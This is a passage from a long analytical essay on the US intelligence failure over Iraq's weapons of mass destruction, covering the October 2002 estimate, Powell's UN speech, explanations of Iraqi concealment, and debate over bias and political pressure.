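| There are enough shipments to show that Iraq's forces already have the weapons | 51% |
| Iraq made the weapons recently | 41% |

An analyst who finds each step fairly convincing may feel about 80 per cent sure of the conclusion, even though the whole argument has only a 41 per cent chance of being sound. The chance that Iraq had resumed production would be somewhat higher, since it could have done so even if the argument about the trucks was wrong. If there was a 10 per cent chance of resumed production in that case, the total would be 47 per cent.

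The second step should have been given a probability well below 80 per cent. An INR analyst told Senate staff that the tanker could also serve as a water truck for fighting fires, which a depot needs even if its explosives are ordinary. A DIA analyst admitted that nobody knew whether the chemical programme still used the tanker. If Iraq would have sent the same truck to a shipment of ordinary shells, its presence was weak evidence that the shells were chemical.

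The agencies also named the four agents that Iraq was supposedly making. According to the Senate committee, analysts had only listed agents that Iraq had made in the past and that they thought it could still make. Naming the agents gives the impression that someone had seen inside a factory.

Some human sources said that Iraq had resumed production, but analysts considered none of their reports highly reliable. One source said that a castor oil factory could be used to make sarin. Castor beans can yield ricin, a different poison, so analysts decided that the factory could make both. An Iraqi chemist who had defected claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognised this as absurd, but they believed his claim that Iraq had learned to stabilise VX and rated his reporting "moderately credible". By correcting or ignoring the implausible parts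 of these accounts, they discarded the best evidence that the sources were unreliable. US intelligence later declared the chemist a fabricator.

The agencies also cited more than two dozen intercepted communications as evidence of a revived chemical programme. When they reviewed these later, they found that only a handful contained anything usable.

### More pictures of the same trucks

The growth in satellite coverage may also explain at least part of the apparent increase in truck movements. Until 2000 the United States had photographed Iraq mainly to support the air patrols over the no-fly zones. In March 2002 it began greatly expanding its coverage of suspected weapons sites, and analysts began to notice the truck movements that same month. One of the most suspicious sites was the Al Musayyib barracks, which the United States had not photographed regularly before because nobody had connected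 it with chemical or biological weapons. Analysts had no earlier record to compare the new pictures with but still concluded that activity there had grown.

Suppose a tanker stands at a depot one day in ten, every year. A satellite that photographs the depot on 10 random days a year will catch the tanker about once, and on 50 random days about five times. Analysts who count only sightings will see a fivefold increase, but dividing the sightings by the number of pictures will show that nothing has changed. This correction works only if someone photographed the site in earlier years. Where satellites had watched a site regularly all along, an increase could be real.

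It is not entirely clear why the analysts missed this. One analyst who had worked on the plan to expand collection told Senate staff that weapons analysts regularly attended the collectors' meetings and could find out whether an apparent increase was real. But two CIA analysts said they had not noticed any increase in collection. The WMD Commission blamed poor communication between the two groups.

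After the invasion, the government's imagery agency looked again at the pictures of Al Musayyib, using the Survey Group's inspections and interviews with former commanders. It concluded that the pictures showed "conventional maintenance and logistical activity". This removed the main support for the claim that Iraq had resumed production, and therefore the reason for thinking that the stockpile had grown.

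### How the biological reports strengthened the chemical case

Some chemical weapons analysts had at times doubted that Iraq had a significant stockpile. According to the WMD Commission, reports of hidden mobile biological plants, mainly from the fabricator Curveball, pushed them "in the other direction". One CIA analyst said much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on the BW [biological weapons] confidence".

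A government that hides biological plants in trucks is more likely to be hiding nerve gas as well, so the inference made some sense. But any doubt about the biological reports should then also have weakened the chemical case. In an example with invented numbers, an analyst thinks a chemical stockpile is 80 per cent likely if Iraq has a biological programme and 50 per cent likely if not. If the analyst is 90 per cent sure of the biological programme, the chance of a chemical stockpile is 77 per cent. If that confidence falls to 20 per cent, the chance falls to 56 per cent. Policymakers who read about the two programmes separately could not have known that both judgments depended partly on Curveball.

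### What readers of the estimate were told

In September 2002 the DIA wrote that there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was producing and stockpiling chemical weapons, although it thought some production had probably resumed. A few weeks later, in the key judgments that opened the October 2002 estimate, it joined the other agencies in stating that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". The sentence appeared only in this summary. The officer responsible for the chemical section said he had meant it to sum up the main text. In an assessment of December 2000, the agencies had introduced a similar claim with "We believe". Analysts from several agencies later told Senate staff that it would have been more accurate to begin the 2002 sentence with "We judge".

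The agencies also wrote that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily" to support weapons production. A CIA analyst later said she and her colleagues did not believe this. The DIA had proposed deleting the word, but did not consider the point important enough for a formal dissent. No agency dissented from any part of the chemical section, so the agencies looked more unanimous than they were.

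An INR analyst pointed out that many people read only the key judgments. Those readers would have found INR's dissent on the nuclear programme at the end of that summary. But they would have missed the agencies' admission on page 13 that they knew "even less" about the programme than before the Gulf War.

The agencies had judged with "high confidence", a term they did not explain, that Iraq had chemical weapons. But in December 2002 the CIA reported that the agencies had only "low confidence" in their ability to monitor the chemical programme. They could still be sure that the weapons existed, but they needed some other good reason. They had Iraq's past behaviour, the gaps in its accounts and a disputed interpretation of some trucks.

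In a November 2002 memorandum, US intelligence analysts wrote that they had "almost no information" on the size, composition or location of Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile. Yet in January 2003 they repeated their earlier figure of 100 to 500 tons in a new estimate.

### The President's briefs and the public White Paper

The President did not depend on the estimate for his view of Iraq. On 17 September 2002, before the agencies had finished it, Senator Richard Lugar said that the President did not have the benefit of such a document. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, replied, "I see the President every morning, six days a week."

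The WMD Commission concluded that these daily briefs overstated the case through "attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data". A daily brief returns to a subject whenever new reporting arrives, so a President can easily mistake several items from one source for separate confirmations.

The CIA published its White Paper, the public version of the estimate, on 4 October 2002, a week before Congress voted on the use of force. Officials had begun work on it in May at the request of a White House committee. They later decided that their summary was too weak and replaced it with a declassified version of the estimate's key judgments, removing many of the qualifications. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) found that the White Paper had dropped "we judge" or "we assess" from five main findings.

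| Subject | Classified estimate | Public White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents. | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents", probably including the same four. |
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", Saddam probably has at least 100 tons and possibly as much as 500. | Saddam "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons". |
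| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" and could deliver them by several means. | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" and could deliver them by the same means, "including potentially against the US Homeland". |

The intelligence officer in charge told Senate staff that he had avoided "we" for stylistic reasons, because nobody had decided which organisation would put its name to the paper and readers would not have known who "we" were. This may well be true, but he could have expressed doubt in other ways. The agencies' 1998 White Paper used "we" only once and relied instead on phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "probably". His explanation also does not account for the added words about the US homeland.

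The agencies also concealed how divided they were. The White Paper said that "most intelligence specialists" thought the aluminium tubes were for centrifuges. The Senate committee pointed out that the four agencies that analysed all types of intelligence were evenly split. The CIA and the DIA had a majority only with the support of two agencies that specialised in intercepted communications and satellite images. Officials said they did not name the dissenters because Iraq might learn that American experts thought the tubes could plausibly be for rockets, and use that as a cover story. That is a real concern, but the White Paper already mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons.

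The White Paper also omitted the agencies' judgment that Iraq appeared, for the time being, to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for fear of strengthening the case for war. The agencies had thought such an attack more likely if Saddam believed his regime was about to fall. The paper did not mention that they had low confidence in their ability to predict when he would use his weapons. One of the officers involved explained that publishing such judgments would have told Saddam what the Americans thought he was thinking. The judgments were in the classified estimate, which members of Congress could read but the public could not.

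The White Paper made the agencies look more certain and more united than they were, although some of the changes made Iraq seem less dangerous. As the Carnegie Endowment notes, the paper omitted the 500-ton maximum, the claim that Iraq had added much of its stockpile in the previous year, and the judgment that it had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. Outsiders could compare the paper only with excerpts from the classified estimate until January 2015, when The Black Vault obtained a much fuller text. Whether political pressure explains the changes is a separate question.

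### How Powell's speech was put together

In December 2002 the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the President, asked the CIA to prepare a response to Iraq's new weapons declaration. The Council found the first draft less detailed than the October 2002 estimate and asked for more detail. On 24 January it asked again because it thought the nuclear case was weak. The officer who had managed the estimate sent over passages from it, including the claim about uranium. The requests for a stronger case therefore led the drafters back to the estimate's flawed judgments.

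By 28 January the White House had decided that Secretary of State Colin Powell would present the case to the UN Security Council. Powell spent several days at CIA headquarters going through the text with analysts and officials. A State Department official told Senate staff that Powell wanted corroboration for everything and that "single source information did not go in the speech". One CIA analyst and one official who took part said they had never heard of such a rule.

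INR reviewed the 31 January draft of Powell's speech and rated the strength of its claims with up to five stars. It marked 38 items as weak or unsubstantiated, and the drafters removed or corrected 28 of them. The CIA had earlier proposed saying that Iraq's aluminium tubes would deform if rolled by hand on a table. Engineers at the Energy Department later said this was wrong, and Powell did not use the claim.

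On 3 February INR called the new draft "vastly improved" but listed seven remaining problems. By the Senate committee's count, the drafters fixed three. They kept the phrase "we know" for claims that rested on human sources. They also kept the claims that Iraqis were driving important files around in cars to avoid inspectors, that a missile brigade was dispersing biological warheads, and that the tubes were far more precise than comparable American rockets required.

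INR also warned that, in Iraq's case, "multiple corroboration" hardly guaranteed that information was authentic. Four sources had described mobile biological plants, so that claim could count as corroborated, even though Curveball was the main source and the DIA had already declared another a fabricator. Powell attributed the claim about the missile brigade to "sources", but the agencies later gave the Senate committee only one report to support it, so it should not have counted as corroborated.

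On 5 February Powell told the Security Council that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources". The Senate committee concluded that much of what the CIA had supplied or approved for the speech was overstated, misleading or incorrect. But it found intelligence supporting some of the newer claims, such as Powell's statement that Saddam had authorised commanders to use chemical weapons.

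Powell showed a picture of trucks at the Amiriyah vaccine institute, taken two days before inspections resumed, and said that such a convoy was "something we almost never see" there. An imagery analyst who had looked through older pictures thought the activity was routine and had told supervisors so informally, but the disagreement seemed small at the time. A colleague who reviewed the pictures after the speech still considered the activity unusual, and their agency had no procedure for an independent review.

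Powell also presented the trucks at Al Musayyib as evidence of chemical weapons. The CIA had told his speechwriters that there were signs of "movement activity" at the site as early as 1999. In the speech, this became a claim that Iraq had been moving chemical weapons through the site for at least three years, although the pictures showed possible chemical shipments only in the spring of 2002. Powell added that a human source had confirmed the movement of chemical weapons "at that time", but the source had described possible movements between August and November. He also said that Iraq had scraped away the earth to hide traces of chemical weapons. The imagery analysts had written that this was possible, but that scraping the ground was also a common fire precaution at ammunition depots.

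## Why Iraq behaved as if it were hiding weapons

Soon after the Gulf War, Iraq did scrape away topsoil to hide weapons work, as Powell later accused it of doing in 2002. Mahdi Al 'Ubaydi, who ran the centrifuge programme, had to disguise his laboratory at Rashdiya from inspectors. He stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and put up an exact replica with no detectable trace of enriched uranium. At first he assumed that Saddam wanted to restart the programme one day. By 1993 he had concluded that inspectors had left little to protect, and that the deceptions had become "more of a reaction against foreign pressure".

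*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025), draws on 'Ubaydi's recollections, recordings of Saddam's private meetings, and the CIA's later studies of its own mistakes. The invading forces captured the recordings in 2003, along with millions of pages of Iraqi records. Together these sources show fairly well what Iraq did after 1991, but scholars still disagree about why.

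### The secret destruction of 1991

In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Economic sanctions would stay until inspectors were satisfied, and a breach would void the ceasefire. Saddam had just ordered the centrifuge work to resume, but the threat of another war changed his mind. Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons industries, advised him to declare only what the UN already knew. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, thought that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack.

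Iraqi leaders expected a short and simple inspection. When the inspectors were more intrusive than that, the leaders "panicked", according to a CIA review quoted by Time, and secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared. The CIA thought they were trying to make their false declarations true "in a legalistic sense". But they also destroyed most of the records, so they could not later prove that the weapons were gone.

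Iraq also withheld some of the surviving proof. It hid documents on how it had used up and destroyed its Scud propellant because they would also have shown that it had made its own oxidiser, a propellant ingredient, before 1991. At Al-Atheer, where Iraq had worked on nuclear weapon design, inspectors demanded either better answers about the site's past or the demolition of eight buildings, and Saddam let them demolish the buildings.

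In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans "everything", including his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and had not received "even a piece of bread" in return. He was exaggerating, since Iraq still had its biological weapons plant at Al-Hakam. American officials called Iraq's habit of admitting only what inspectors could prove "cheat and retreat", and the description was accurate until 1995.

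### Kamil's defection and the chicken farm

By May 1995 Iraq could not explain what had happened to 17 tons of biological material, and Saddam's advisers discussed how much to confess. Aziz wanted to admit to a past biological programme, because he thought France and Russia would then support easing the sanctions. Kamil agreed that Iraq had to reveal something but advised against admitting that it had put biological agents into weapons. In July Iraq followed this advice, confessing to the programme but denying making weapons.

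On 7 August Kamil fled to Jordan. He told UN inspectors and American intelligence about biological warheads for Scud missiles, a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb in 1990 and a secret purchasing network in Europe. The Iraqi government did not know how much he would say. Within a week, the official who dealt with the inspectors had listed everything Kamil knew about and noted whether Iraq had declared it, and Iraq then admitted to all of it.

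Officials wanted to blame Kamil, whom they considered a traitor, for hiding evidence rather than admit that the state had done it. They packed documents, microfiches, computer disks and some centrifuge materials into boxes, drove them to a chicken farm he owned outside Baghdad and locked them in a henhouse. On 18 August a security officer hinted to the inspectors that they should look there.

The CIA later concluded that Iraq's disclosures were "a genuine attempt to come clean on programs albeit while saving face", and that major concealment operations ended in 1995. At the time, however, the disclosures made Iraq look like a more successful liar than before, because they revealed more work on biological bombs, warheads and spray tanks than the UN had suspected.

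That conclusion was natural, because a government that was still cheating would also have confessed to whatever Kamil could reveal and kept quiet about the rest. But Kamil had run the programmes and knew nearly everything about them. To tell a full confession from a partial one, analysts needed to ask what Iraq could have hidden from its own head of weapons production, or started since he left. Vice President Dick Cheney drew a different lesson. He said that defections often revealed more than inspections did, a view that would have given more weight to stories like Curveball's.

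### The CIA's review of its own mistake

*Misreading Intentions*, a secret 16-page review that the CIA completed in January 2006, says that "clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency" went undetected and even seemed to confirm that Iraq could hide its programmes. The CIA released the review in 2012, with many passages blacked out, after a six-year effort by the National Security Archive.

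By the end of 1995, what Iraq was saying "was, for the most part, accurate", according to the review discussed in SASS Institute's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012). The reviewers wrote that analysts had not spent enough time considering whether Iraq had changed. Analysts had looked for weapons because weapons mattered most to the United States, and had given less thought to what "a paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect, such as its security and its reputation. They had correctly detected deceptions but misread the reasons for them.

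The reviewers also offered the partial excuse that Iraq's outward behaviour had changed only slightly. Iraqi officials still argued with inspectors, delayed them and made concessions reluctantly. Other passages, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?*, describe how each side then deepened the other's distrust. Iraq's attempts to "close the books" renewed the hunt for hidden weapons. This persuaded Iraqi leaders that inspections were political and would never end the sanctions, so they cooperated less, which the analysts took as a further sign of guilt.

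### The orders to clean sites

Powell quoted intercepted orders to clean sites to the Security Council as proof of a cover-up. But *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) reports that, according to Iraqi records, the government gave these orders because it feared inspectors would find residue from a long-ended programme and mistake it for a current one.

This fear was realistic, because chemical traces can outlast the weapons that left them, and Iraq had no records to show when it had destroyed its weapons. A Pentagon study of the captured documents found that American intelligence in 2002 mistook Iraqi messages about complying with inspections for messages about hiding weapons, according to a notice of the study's findings on the security website OODA Loop.

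Iraq cleaned its sites because it feared inspectors would find residue from its old weapons programs. That fear does not explain why it kept inspectors out between 1998 and 2002, when letting them in might have ended the sanctions.

### A bluff against Iran

The best-known explanation is that Saddam was bluffing. On this account, he had given up his weapons but wanted Iran, which he had fought from 1980 to 1988, to think he might still have them. An Iraqi general called this strategy "deterrence by doubt".

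Much of the support for this explanation comes from Saddam himself. George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him after his capture, had orders to find out why the intelligence had been so wrong. After weeks of questioning, Saddam let slip that he had feared an Iranian invasion. The National Security Archive summarises one of the interviews as an admission that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran unsure of what he had. American researchers also interviewed former Iraqi officials. Several had continued to believe for months after the invasion that Iraq might have a hidden arsenal, though none claimed to know of one.

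Helfont argues that the Iraqi archives contradict the claim that Saddam bluffed about having WMD to deter his enemies. Saddam's government had told the world for a decade that it had no such weapons, and there is no solid evidence that Iraqis claimed otherwise before 2003. Scholars have found no trace in the captured records of a plan for "deterrence by doubt". The general who coined the phrase later withdrew it, saying that Western news reports had influenced him and that Saddam had "never signaled the existence of WMD". Pauly, who studied many of the same meetings, also found no new evidence of a bluff.

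If Saddam had been bluffing for a decade, his records ought to mention it, but they don't. He habitually recorded his meetings, including some in which his advisers openly discussed what to hide from the UN. In a recorded meeting in 1998, he told senior officials that they might think Iraq still had hidden weapons, and then said, "We have nothing; not even one screw." The remark may also explain why some officials believed in a hidden arsenal. Saddam had told them the truth but evidently expected some of them not to believe it.

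A weaker version of the theory is still plausible. Saddam did fear Iran, and he could have welcomed Iranian uncertainty without planning it. An American study of his decisions found that when he told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, he "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack. If that account is right, Iran gave him a reason to tolerate suspicion, but this does not show that he set out to create it. If he had been trying to preserve doubt, he would hardly have readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and declared that he had none of these weapons.

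### Protecting the men who protected Saddam

The political scientist Gregory Koblentz has proposed that Saddam was hiding his security service. As Helfont explains, the Special Security Organization spied on Iraq's other spies and on the ruling party to prevent coups. When Iraq tried to hide weapons after the Gulf War, Saddam gave the job to this organization because he trusted it most, so the men who knew where the weapons had been also kept him in power.

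After Kamil's defection, UN inspectors began to investigate how Iraq had hidden things as well as what it had hidden. They asked to visit palaces and military sites and to learn how the security service worked. This was sensible, because they could not trust Iraq's new account until they understood how it had deceived them before. But American intelligence had worked with the inspectors and penetrated their organisation, and the United States had backed an attempted coup against Saddam. To prove that he had no weapons, he would have had to show a government that wanted to overthrow him how his bodyguards worked.

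Saddam Hussein's refusal to cooperate with inspectors should have worried an analyst only to the extent that he would have been less likely to refuse if he had no hidden weapons. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a regime with hidden weapons would obstruct a visit to a palace 95 per cent of the time. Obstruction would still be weak evidence of weapons if a regime without them would obstruct almost as often.

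| Chance that a regime without weapons would also obstruct | Likelihood ratio | Belief in weapons, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (it has nothing to hide) | 9.5 | 90% |
| 80% (it is afraid of a coup) | 1.2 | 54% |

Analysts who assumed that only a guilty regime would keep inspectors out of a palace therefore treated nearly worthless evidence as strong. According to Helfont, the CIA admitted this mistake in its 2006 review.

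Koblentz's account fits the late 1990s best, when the disputes were about palaces and security sites. It doesn't explain as much about 1991, when Iraq was still hiding banned weapons, or about the technical questions that Iraq failed to answer because it had destroyed the files.

### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how Iraq trapped itself by lying about its weapons. A state that has lied remains under sanctions if it keeps denying everything, but each confession proves that it lied before and makes others less willing to lift the sanctions.

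Saddam's recorded complaints show his growing frustration. In November 1993, after two years of objections, Iraq accepted long-term monitoring of its factories, hoping that the sanctions would end at once, but they stayed in place. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to press for an end to the sanctions, then backed down when the United States responded. When the inspectors returned to questions about missiles in early 1995, he compared it to closing a file and then searching for its key. By 1996 he was telling his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

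His choice can be set out in a small table:

| | Disclosure would end the sanctions | The sanctions would stay anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Iraq discloses everything** | The sanctions end, but Iraq's enemies learn its secrets. | The sanctions stay, and Iraq's enemies learn its secrets. |
| **Iraq resists** | The sanctions stay, and Iraq keeps its secrets. | The sanctions stay, and Iraq keeps its secrets. |

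Resistance is always better in the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column disclosure is better if ending the sanctions is worth more to Saddam than keeping his secrets. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that relief is worth 10 points to him and that exposing his secrets loses him 3, whether or not relief follows. He should then disclose only if he thinks the chance of relief is above 30 per cent. He would expect to gain 2 points by disclosing if the chance were 50 per cent, and to lose 2 if it were 10 per cent.

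The three explanations affect different parts of this sum, so more than one can be true. Fear of Iran and of a coup made disclosure seem more dangerous, and the cheater's dilemma made it less likely to bring relief. The table leaves out military force, which made resistance more dangerous, but in 1998 Saddam expected the worst from the Americans and accepted the risk of bombing.

Saddam had reason to think that sanctions relief was unlikely. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Rolf Ekéus, the first head of UNSCOM, later said that lifting the sanctions had been "politically untenable for the American leadership". In August 1998 Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating with inspectors. That October, Congress made the overthrow of Saddam's government official American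 policy.

Braut-Hegghammer also found that the Iraqi state was bad at carrying out its own policy. She describes principal-agent problems, which arise when a leader depends on subordinates who have different information and interests. Officials feared that even permitted disclosures would anger Saddam, and his orders did not always reach lower ranks clearly, so different parts of the government contradicted one another. A frightened official who withheld a file on his own initiative looked to outsiders like part of a central plan to deceive.

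Pauly accepts much of this but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. Threats work only if the target believes that giving in will stop the punishment, and Washington never convincingly promised that it would. This is a fair criticism of American policy after 1995. It is weaker for the earlier years, because Iraq was still hiding a biological programme, and a promise to lift sanctions in return for full disclosure could not have been fulfilled until Iraq disclosed it. Iraq could also try to persuade France and Russia, which were willing to reward partial compliance.

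Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain why Saddam let inspectors back in 2002, when he had less reason than ever to expect a reward. The threat of invasion had made refusal much more dangerous, and Saddam may still have hoped for a reward. *The CIA misread Saddam*, an October 2004 news report in The Vindicator, quotes a former CIA officer whom a senior Iraqi contacted shortly before the war. The officer thought the Iraqis believed "they could cut a deal". Other Iraqis had given up hope. In February 2003 an official told Hans Blix that the war was "a done deal" whatever either of them did.

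According to the same news report, Saddam greatly overestimated the CIA's ability to spy. If he assumed that American intelligence already knew he had no weapons, further demands for proof would have looked like a pretext. Iraqi scientists apparently saw them that way. When Americans questioned them after the invasion, they were surprised that a former inspector still wanted to resolve the old gaps in the accounts, because they had thought those questions were a ruse.

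### When ambiguity about weapons is rational

Saddam may not have been bluffing, but *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) uses Iraq as an example in analysing whether a bluff would make sense. It models the question as a game between two countries. A small power starts without advanced weapons and decides whether to pay for a programme to develop them, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who cost very little and never make mistakes. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack.

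Neither side knows the other's character. The big power may be a dove, which never attacks, or a hawk, which always does. It may also be an opportunist, which attacks a country it knows to be unarmed but is normally deterred by weapons. The small power is probably normal, but there is a small chance it is "crazy", meaning it might share its weapons with terrorists.

An unarmed country in this game has good reason to refuse inspections, which would show opportunists that it is safe to attack. The bluff works only if armed countries refuse too, since otherwise a refusal would reveal that a country is unarmed. In the model, armed countries refuse because showing their weapons would make them look crazy, and the big power might attack to disarm them. An opportunist therefore can't tell from a refusal whether a country is armed and has to guess.

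Suppose the big power has a 30 per cent chance of being a dove, 60 per cent of being an opportunist and 10 per cent of being a hawk. A country that reveals it is unarmed faces a 70 per cent risk of attack, from opportunists and hawks. If uncertainty deters half the opportunists, refusing inspections cuts the risk to 40 per cent. But refusing can also backfire, because the other opportunists may attack a country that really is armed, when knowing about its weapons would have deterred them. Whether ambiguity helps the small power overall depends on which effect is larger.

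Surprisingly, the big power can benefit from ambiguity too. If inspectors expose every weak country, weak countries have a stronger reason to arm. Ambiguity gives them some protection without weapons, so they are less likely to build any. This benefits every type of big power only if weapons programmes are neither too cheap nor too expensive, relative to their chance of success and the value of the weapons. The small power will probably arm anyway if they are cheap, and will stay unarmed if they are very expensive, even when everyone can see that it is weak.

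Iraq fits this model poorly. The small power in the game stays silent, but Iraq repeatedly said it had no weapons. Inspectors in the game can establish at once whether a country has weapons, whereas Iraq had destroyed the records that might have convinced the real inspectors. The game also has no sanctions, so a country gives up nothing by keeping inspectors out.

The model also has only one adversary, while Iraq had at least two. Doubt about whether Iraq had weapons might have deterred Iran, but the United States gave the suspected weapons as its reason to attack. Baliga and Sjöström briefly consider an opponent like this, a "tough dove" that would attack an armed country but leave an unarmed one alone. If that describes the United States in 2003, Saddam should have done everything he could to prove that he was unarmed. But if President Bush had already decided on war, as several of his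 reported remarks suggest, proof would not have helped.

A later model comes closer to Iraq's position. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, considers a country with one enemy that would attack if the country were weak and another that would attack if it were growing strong. Ambiguity can be rational for such a country too, depending on how aggressive the two enemies are and how good their intelligence is. The quality of their intelligence would have been critical for Saddam, because a bluff that fooled Washington but not Tehran would have exposed him to an American invasion and given him no protection from Iran.

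## Whether bias, political pressure or thin evidence caused the error

People who have studied the October 2002 estimate largely agree about what was wrong with it, but they still disagree about why. The three main explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Exact claim | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | Careful analysts with the same evidence would have reached a different conclusion. | The mistakes began before war was likely, and analysts who reasoned better came closer to the truth. |
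| Political pressure | The same analysts would have reached a different conclusion if their leaders had not wanted a war. | Judgments changed when policy changed, without new evidence to match. Services whose governments opposed the war disagreed. |
| Misleading evidence | Careful analysts under no pressure would also have concluded that Iraq probably had weapons. | Independent observers made the same mistake. Correcting the analysts' errors lowers their confidence without reversing their conclusion. |

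More than one explanation can be true, because the agencies made three errors. They believed that Iraq had weapons, they were far too sure of it, and they did not reconsider when inspectors found nothing. Political pressure, for example, might explain why they were so sure without explaining why they believed it in the first place.

### The case for faulty reasoning

The WMD Commission mainly blamed poor tradecraft (the methods analysts use to test and weigh information) and said that poor management had made it worse. The timing supports this. Curveball's reports began to arrive in 2000 and the CIA misjudged the aluminium tubes in April 2001, both well before the government was preparing for war.

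The Commission also found that analysts had never seriously weighed how Saddam's political situation might affect his decisions about weapons. Soon after the Gulf War they predicted he would concentrate on getting the sanctions lifted, and in December 1993 they called the sanctions his "Achilles' heel". The UN had made disarmament the condition for lifting them, so he had a reason to disarm. But the 1993 estimate assumed he would not fully comply with UN resolutions. When Iraq later tried to open private channels to Washington, analysts dismissed this as public relations.

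The commissioners conceded, however, that an analyst who had considered Saddam's situation would more likely than not still have concluded that he had kept his programmes. The failure to consider it therefore explains why the agencies had no alternative explanation ready when the inspectors found nothing, but it probably did not cause the original mistake.

Bad reasoning can also produce right answers. Wald (2006), in *Analysts and Policymakers*, writes that the Commission, on which she served, saw many of the same faults on a smaller scale in American intelligence on Libya and Afghanistan. The Commission still credited the agencies with some success on Libya. The same habits did more damage in Iraq, where the truth was much further from what analysts expected.

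The dissents are better evidence for this explanation. The Energy Department was right about the tubes because it knew more about centrifuges and checked the measurements. In other disputes, according to Jervis, the dissenters differed from the majority mainly in what they found plausible. The State Department's INR correctly doubted the Niger story because it thought Iraq was "bound to be caught" if it tried to buy uranium there. Air Force intelligence, also correctly, did not believe the drones were for biological weapons, so it saw no reason for Iraq to fly them over the United States.

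### What the inquiries found about pressure

The Senate committee reported in 2004 finding no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgments about Iraq's weapons. The WMD Commission reached the same conclusion. The analysts it interviewed all denied changing a judgment because of political pressure, and a former head of INR said that policymakers "never once applied any pressure" for a particular answer on Iraq. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation, who investigates complaints that politics has distorted analysis, also found no such case, but he was looking into the CIA's apparent delay in correcting itself after the invasion.

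Two analysts at NGIC, the Army's intelligence centre, accused the officer in charge of the estimate of deliberately leaving out their view that Iraq had only 10 to 100 tons of chemical agent. The Commission examined the accusation and found that NGIC had suggested softer wording but had passed up several chances to record a dissent.

These findings depend heavily on what analysts said about themselves. An analyst who had given in to pressure would have had good reason to deny it, or might not have realised it. When a Senate investigator told Richard Kerr, who had reviewed the CIA's work, that the committee could not find anyone who had felt pushed, he replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you." The Commission's mandate did not cover policymakers' use of intelligence, and it interviewed several policymakers only to learn how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments.

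Kerr may have been right, but this argument has the same weakness as the CIA's argument about the mobile laboratories. If testimony about pressure is taken to prove that it existed, and silence to prove that it was intimidating, no interview could count against the claim of pressure. The denials should slightly lower one's belief in direct pressure.

Three Democratic senators, John D. Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, added their own views to the committee's 2004 report. They complained that it did not fully explain the "environment of intense pressure" in which analysts worked after officials had publicly stated their own conclusions. They cited the CIA's ombudsman, who told the committee that the "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. Their evidence shows that officials pressed analysts hard, but much of it concerned Iraq's supposed links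 to al-Qaeda, so it does not show that the pressure changed the judgments about weapons.

### A climate in which war seemed certain

Paul Pillar was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005. In a 2006 Council on Foreign Relations talk, *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, he said that the inquiries had in effect asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and had naturally heard that nobody had. He thought politics had influenced them more subtly. Officials' questions determined how the agencies spent their time. Dozens of analysts, perhaps without noticing, may each have chosen slightly stronger words. Drafts that suited the administration's policy passed review more easily.

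The Commission noticed this uneven treatment of drafts but, according to Pillar, did not ask why managers behaved that way. He thought they wanted to keep unwelcome papers off policymakers' desks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* replied that his account made a stronger case against the intelligence agencies than against the Bush administration, because the pressure seemed to come from inside the agencies. This is a fair point about blame, but if managers were anticipating what the White House wanted, its preferences still affected the result.

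The Commission's own evidence partly supports Pillar. The officer who held his post described a "zeitgeist" in which analysts increasingly thought war was inevitable, although he did not think it had dictated their conclusions. Some WINPAC analysts said that managers rewarded work that fitted the consensus, and the Commission believed that some analysts had expected other conclusions to be unwelcome. But analysts elsewhere in the CIA made similar complaints. In an April 2004 survey, 17 per cent of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 per cent in the CIA's analytical directorate as a whole.

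The Commission also found that the prospect of war, particularly after the September 2001 attacks, had encouraged worst-case analysis. Policymakers can reasonably prepare for an unlikely disaster, but if an analyst has already raised the estimate to reflect the worst case, they count the danger twice. Suppose, for illustration, that an official will act against a threat that is at least 40 per cent likely, a threshold that already allows for how terrible the weapons would be. If an analyst thinks the threat is 30 per cent likely but reports 60 per cent to be safe, the official will act when, by his own standard, he should not.

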